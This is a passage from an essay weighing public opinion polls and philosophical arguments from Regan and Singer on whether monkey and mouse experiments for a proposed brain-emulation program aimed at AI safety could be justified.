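Polls by campaigners have filled part of the gap. In February 2021 YouGov surveyed 1,751 British adults for the charity Animal Free Research UK, and 68 percent wanted an end to animal experiments in medical research, according to PharmiWeb's *Clear majority of Britons want end to animal testing in UK labs* (2021). The Vegan Society's *Are we still a nation of animal lovers?* reports that in 2026, 71 percent of people in the UK called testing medicine on animals unacceptable. The society surveyed 2,000 people using a four-point scale with no neutral answer, according to Plant Based News' *Most Brits Are Opposed To Bloodsports, Animal Testing, Fur, And Factory Farming*.

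These figures do not necessarily contradict the official survey, because someone can want animal experiments to end and still accept them until a substitute exists. When YouGov asked Britons about testing the ingredients of medicines on animals where no alternative exists, 47 percent found it acceptable and 30 percent did not. An emulation program would therefore depend heavily on persuading people that it had no alternative, and a licensing authority would press it on the same point.

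The most useful EU-wide figures come from a Eurobarometer survey of more than 26,000 people, published in June 2010, which asked separately about small and large animals. Understanding Animal Research's *European public opinion divided* reports that 66 percent would let scientists use animals like mice if this produced new information about human health problems. For dogs and monkeys, 44 percent agreed and 37 percent disagreed, even though the stated purpose was to help "sort out human health problems" rather than just to produce information about them. Agreement ranged from 29 percent in Luxembourg to 65 percent in Spain, according to Faunalytics' *Science And Technology Report*. These differences could matter to a program that can choose its host country, though 16 years of campaigning may have changed them.

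German evidence is weaker. The campaign group Ärzte gegen Tierversuche summarises a survey in which about 90 percent of respondents thought it important to protect mice, more than 80 percent fish and about 60 percent fruit flies. The respondents seem to have come from several countries, and people who want to protect mice may still accept some experiments on them, so the survey does not measure how many Germans would forbid the work. It does suggest that a program should allow for objections to its use of mice.

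### Mouse or monkey, knowledge or cure

Ipsos' *Attitudes Towards Experimentation on Live Animals* reports the poll most relevant to emulation, in which its predecessor MORI interviewed 2,009 people across Great Britain on 5–8 March 1999. Half the sample answered questions about mice and the other half about monkeys. For each purpose, people said whether they approved of experiments that would not subject the animals to pain, illness or surgery, and then whether they approved of experiments that would. The table gives the percentage who approved.

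| Purpose | Mice, no suffering | Mice, suffering | Monkeys, no suffering | Monkeys, suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying how hearing works | 70 | 36 | 56 | 21 |
| Developing a painkiller | 73 | 47 | 64 | 35 |
| Developing an AIDS vaccine | 77 | 57 | 69 | 44 |
| Developing a drug for childhood leukaemia | 83 | 65 | 75 | 52 |

Replacing mice with monkeys lowered approval by 12 to 15 points when the animals would suffer. Replacing a leukaemia drug with research on hearing lowered it by about 30 points, and adding suffering to the hearing research lowered it by about 35. More people approved of making monkeys suffer for a leukaemia drug than of making mice suffer to learn how hearing works. Saying that some of the animals might die gave almost the same results as saying that they would suffer.

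The true gap between mice and monkeys may be larger, because the people asked about monkeys had first heard an introduction about new treatments for leukaemia and AIDS, and the people asked about mice had not. The introduction strongly affected answers to the opening question, whether scientists should be allowed to experiment on live animals at all. Of those who heard it, 45 percent agreed, compared with 24 percent of those who didn't hear it. In the 2018 survey, people picked acceptable species from a list. For medical research that benefits people, 44 percent chose mice, 16 percent chose small monkeys such as marmosets, and 14 percent chose macaques.

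*Let the people speak* (Aldhous, Coghlan and Copley, 1999), New Scientist's article on the 1999 poll, concluded that most people weigh the pros and cons of each experiment. This is a little generous, given how much a short introduction changed people's answers. But the pattern in the table is sensible and consistent, and people who judge experiments one at a time may be open to a new argument.

Emulation work on monkeys would fall near the top right-hand corner of the table, because it involves surgery and would produce basic knowledge. The closest figures for public approval are therefore about a fifth for monkeys and a little over a third for mice. Applying them to emulation is only an inference, and the poll is 27 years old; acceptance has probably fallen since. The figures could also be too low, because people who believed that emulation might prevent a disaster could see it as more like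 the leukaemia drug than the study of hearing.

A program could run an inexpensive survey experiment to test whether mentioning AI raises or lowers public support. Half the sample would be told that researchers want to implant electrodes in monkeys, record from them for two years and then kill them, in order to understand the brain. The other half would be told the same thing, but with AI safety as the reason. Some people may object to copying human minds regardless of what happens to the animals. According to Gallup, only 27 percent of Americans find cloning animals morally acceptable, which suggests that technologies that seem unnatural can face widespread opposition.

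### Swiss voters on bans and primate rights

Voters in a referendum have more reason than survey respondents to consider the consequences of their choice. On 13 February 2022, the Swiss voted on a constitutional ban on all experiments on animals and people. It would also have banned imports of new products developed with such experiments. About 79 percent voted against it, and it lost in every canton.

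On the same day, about three-quarters of voters in the canton of Basel-Stadt rejected a proposal to give primates a right to life and to physical and mental integrity. The Federal Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 that such rights would directly bind only the canton's public bodies, so the change would have had little practical effect on the drug companies that the city's economy depends on.

The proposal's severity explains the national result better than affection for animal research does. The ban could have cut patients off from new medicines, which made it easy to oppose, and the government and all the large parties opposed it. Swiss voters had also rejected bans in 1985 and 1993, with more than 70 percent voting against each time. But in 1992 a proposal to restrict animal experiments without abolishing them won about 44 percent of the vote. A modest measure, such as ending monkey brain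 experiments that have no medical purpose, might do better.

Campaigners have since launched another national initiative to end animal experiments. Even if it fails, an emulation program could not treat the result as permission. Zurich's refusals to allow monkey research stood although Swiss voters had already rejected two bans.

### A benefit that is not medical

Most public support for animal research depends on helping sick people, which is not the main purpose of emulation. Its supporters can reply that the same data would have medical uses. Detailed maps and recordings of visual cortex could help engineers design implants for blind people, and a better understanding of inhibitory neurons could help in treating epilepsy. Half of Americans accept animal research on brain conditions, so this reply could persuade many people.

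The program could honestly claim medical benefits only within limits. It would use healthy brains and sample areas evenly, whereas scientists looking for an epilepsy treatment would study animals with seizures and focus on the areas where seizures start. The medical value would be a by-product, perhaps enough to justify some of the experiments but not 182 macaques or a rush to finish before a pause ends. The program could make the claim more credible by funding medical researchers to use its data from the first year. If it mentioned blindness and epilepsy only in press releases, critics would be right to call the medical claim a disguise.

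Supporters could also argue that people tolerate more in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies and public laboratories tested vaccines on macaques, and governments prioritized this work with little public resistance. But tolerating the tests did not mean approving of them. In the February 2021 YouGov poll, 68 percent of Britons wanted an end to medical experiments on animals, at a time when millions of people in the country were receiving vaccines that had been tested on animals.

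The comparison has other weaknesses. People could see the pandemic's victims, the vaccines arrived within a year, and poll respondents stood to receive one. An AI catastrophe would have to seem just as real to justify similar measures, and the program's results would be many years away. A pause could even reduce the sense of emergency, because some people would conclude that the danger had passed. But governments would be unlikely to agree to a pause unless many voters already feared AI, and those voters might accept experiments they would reject today.

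### Size, speed and secrecy

A crash program would be a bigger target for campaigners than separate laboratories. They could campaign against it by name, add up all its animals and blame the whole program for a failure in one building. Its supporters can answer that it would use few animals compared with the number Europe already uses in experiments, and that one organisation could impose the same standards of pain relief, housing and night care everywhere. Both points are true, but the first is much stronger for mice than for rhesus monkeys. A stronger answer would be to begin with the 20 macaques needed to test ten areas of the cortex and make any larger order depend on the result.

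Haste is harder to defend, because reviewers need time to ask whether an experiment is necessary, and an organisation racing a deadline will want to cut that time short. The usual reply is that a program can speed up review without skipping steps by paying for more reviewers and vets. COVID-19 vaccines are a partial precedent. Regulators examined results as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete file, and companies began manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

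The companies were risking mainly money, however. An emulation program that started on monkeys before its fish and mouse results were in would risk harming animals unnecessarily. It could copy the faster paperwork and still wait for those results, which determine whether it needs monkeys at all. That would save months, though perhaps not the years its planners wanted.

Governments that considered emulation strategically important might classify the program, which would conflict with the European legal requirement to publish a summary of each approved animal project. In the 2018 British survey, 41 percent of people associated animal research organisations with secrecy, more than chose any other description. A third thought it acceptable for campaigners to film secretly inside laboratories. Classified experiments on monkeys would confirm what many people suspect and make secret filming seem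 justified.

Most of what a government would want to hide has little to do with the animals. It could keep its modelling software and the details of its microscopes secret and still publish how many monkeys it used, what it did to them, how many became ill and how they died. British ministers have given Parliament figures on animal experiments at the military laboratory at Porton Down, so even defence research does not require complete secrecy. But if the program said that its experiments might help to prevent a catastrophe and classified the reasons, only reviewers with security clearance could judge that claim.

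Who explains the research also matters. In 2018, 45 percent of Britons trusted the vets who look after research animals to give balanced information, and 40 percent trusted universities. Only 6 percent trusted politicians, and the same share trusted companies that carry out animal research. A program led by ministers and technology companies would therefore have some of the least trusted spokesmen.

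### Multiplying a catastrophe by a small chance

The moral case for the experiments is that an AI catastrophe might kill everyone, and the suffering of a few hundred monkeys and thousands of mice is tiny by comparison. On this view, anyone who accepts animal experiments to treat a disease should also accept these, even if they reduce the danger only slightly.

But the experiments deserve credit only for the reduction in risk that they themselves cause. An emulation that arrived after the pause had ended and more powerful AI had been built might prevent nothing, and an experiment that merely confirmed what scientists would have learned from human tissue would make no difference. The following numbers are invented to show how the argument works:

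- A catastrophe would kill 8 billion people.
- A human emulation that arrived in time would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point.
- The program has a 5 percent chance of producing one in time.
- If it does, there is a 1 percent chance that it would have failed without the monkey experiments.

The expected number of lives saved is then

8 billion × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 40,000

With 182 macaques, this comes to about 220 people for each monkey. Someone who put the last probability at one in 10,000 would get 400 lives, or about two for each monkey. Even this pessimistic estimate would seem worthwhile to anyone who would sacrifice one monkey to save one person.

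The calculation leaves out harm to people. Anna Salamon warned that better knowledge of the brain could also help someone build dangerous brain-like AI. If the monkey results had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, the expected loss would be 80,000 lives. That is twice the expected gain, so the experiments would be wrong even if monkeys did not matter. Nobody can estimate such small chances well enough to know whether the gain or the loss is larger. Counting future generations would not help, because it would multiply both.

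Of the four numbers, a program can do most to investigate the last, the chance that the monkeys make the difference. If patient recordings and human tissue would answer the same question in time, that chance is close to zero, and so is the monkeys' share of the benefit. The expected-benefit argument therefore requires a search for alternatives, just as animal protection law does. It also favours experiments whose results would change what the program does next, because the size of the catastrophe cannot justify a recording that would alter no decision.

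Even with these limits, refusing to use 20 monkeys would be hard to justify by weighing harms and benefits if careful people concluded that emulation was likely to make AI safer, that it could arrive in time, and that only experiments on monkeys could show whether the method worked. An opponent would then have to argue that some things should not be done to an animal even for a very large benefit.

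### Regan's rights view

The American philosopher Tom Regan argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that some animals are "subjects-of-a-life", beings that perceive, remember, want things, feel emotions and have lives that can go well or badly for them. He held that all such beings have equal inherent value, and therefore a right not to be treated merely as a resource for others. Regan was confident that this covered normal mammals aged a year or more, and he wanted to give younger animals the benefit of the doubt.

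On this view, the 40,000 expected lives cannot justify the experiments. People would not let researchers implant electrodes in an orphan without consent and then kill the child, however many others might benefit, and Regan thought that a monkey's rights rule out the same treatment. Using 20 macaques instead of 182, or mice instead of macaques, would reduce the number of wrongs, but the remaining experiments would still be wrong. He wanted to abolish animal experiments.

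A defender of emulation could use one of Regan's own examples against him. Regan imagined four people and a dog in a lifeboat that can hold only four, and held that the dog should go overboard because death would harm it less than it would harm any of the people. He said the people should be saved even if the choice were between them and a million dogs. The defender might argue that if AI threatened both people and monkeys, their situation would be like that of the people and the dog in the lifeboat.

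Regan answered that everyone in the lifeboat is already in danger, whereas researchers take healthy animals and transfer others' risks to them. The monkeys in an emulation laboratory might also die in an AI catastrophe, but to lower that risk, which people created, the program would subject them to a harm they would not otherwise face. Regan's reply is good because the lifeboat example concerns who should be saved when not everyone can be, and does not show that people may breed animals in order to sacrifice them.

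Regan's view appears to forbid killing one mouse even if doing so were certain to save 8 billion people, which most people would find impossible to accept. Some philosophers who believe in rights therefore allow an exception when the stakes are high enough. This exception would help an emulation program less than it seems to, because the case for making an exception is clearest when the disaster is otherwise certain and the act is sure to prevent it. In the invented example, the monkey experiments have only a one in 200,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

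### Singer's test for monkey research

Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975), holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species, so a monkey's pain counts as much as similar pain in a person. He bases his argument on the consequences of acts rather than on rights, so he can accept an experiment whose benefits are large enough.

In a 2006 BBC documentary, the Oxford neurosurgeon Tipu Aziz told Peter Singer that research on about 100 monkeys had contributed to brain surgery that had helped 40,000 people, most of them with Parkinson's disease. Singer agreed that such research could be justified if there had been no other way to discover the treatment. This followed from what he had always argued, though newspapers presented it as a change of mind.

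Singer added that before using a monkey, experimenters should ask whether they would be willing to do the same to a human being with a similar level of awareness, such as someone with severe and permanent brain damage. Most would fail this test, and he thinks those who do are favouring their own species in the way a racist favours his own race. Carl Cohen, an American philosopher who defended animal research, replied that all humans have rights because they belong to a kind of being capable of moral judgement, even if some individuals cannot exercise it. Singer considers it arbitrary to judge an individual by the abilities of its group.

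The test is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on the expected-benefit argument. If saving an expected 40,000 lives justifies implanting electrodes in monkeys, it would seem to justify doing the same to a few people without their consent, since their brains would be more informative. Supporters who reject that, as nearly all would, need a reason beyond the expected benefit, such as Cohen's, for treating monkeys differently.

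Aziz also had evidence that an emulation program would lack, because his 40,000 patients already existed and doctors could describe what the operation had done for them. The 40,000 lives in the invented example rest on guesses, and the real result could be 400 or a net loss. Singer still opposes the routine use of animals in research, though he accepts that an occasional experiment may be right. His reasoning could support a small test on macaques if nothing else could answer the question and the answer was likely to matter. It gives much less support to ordering several hundred monkeys before anyone knows whether the method works in a mouse.
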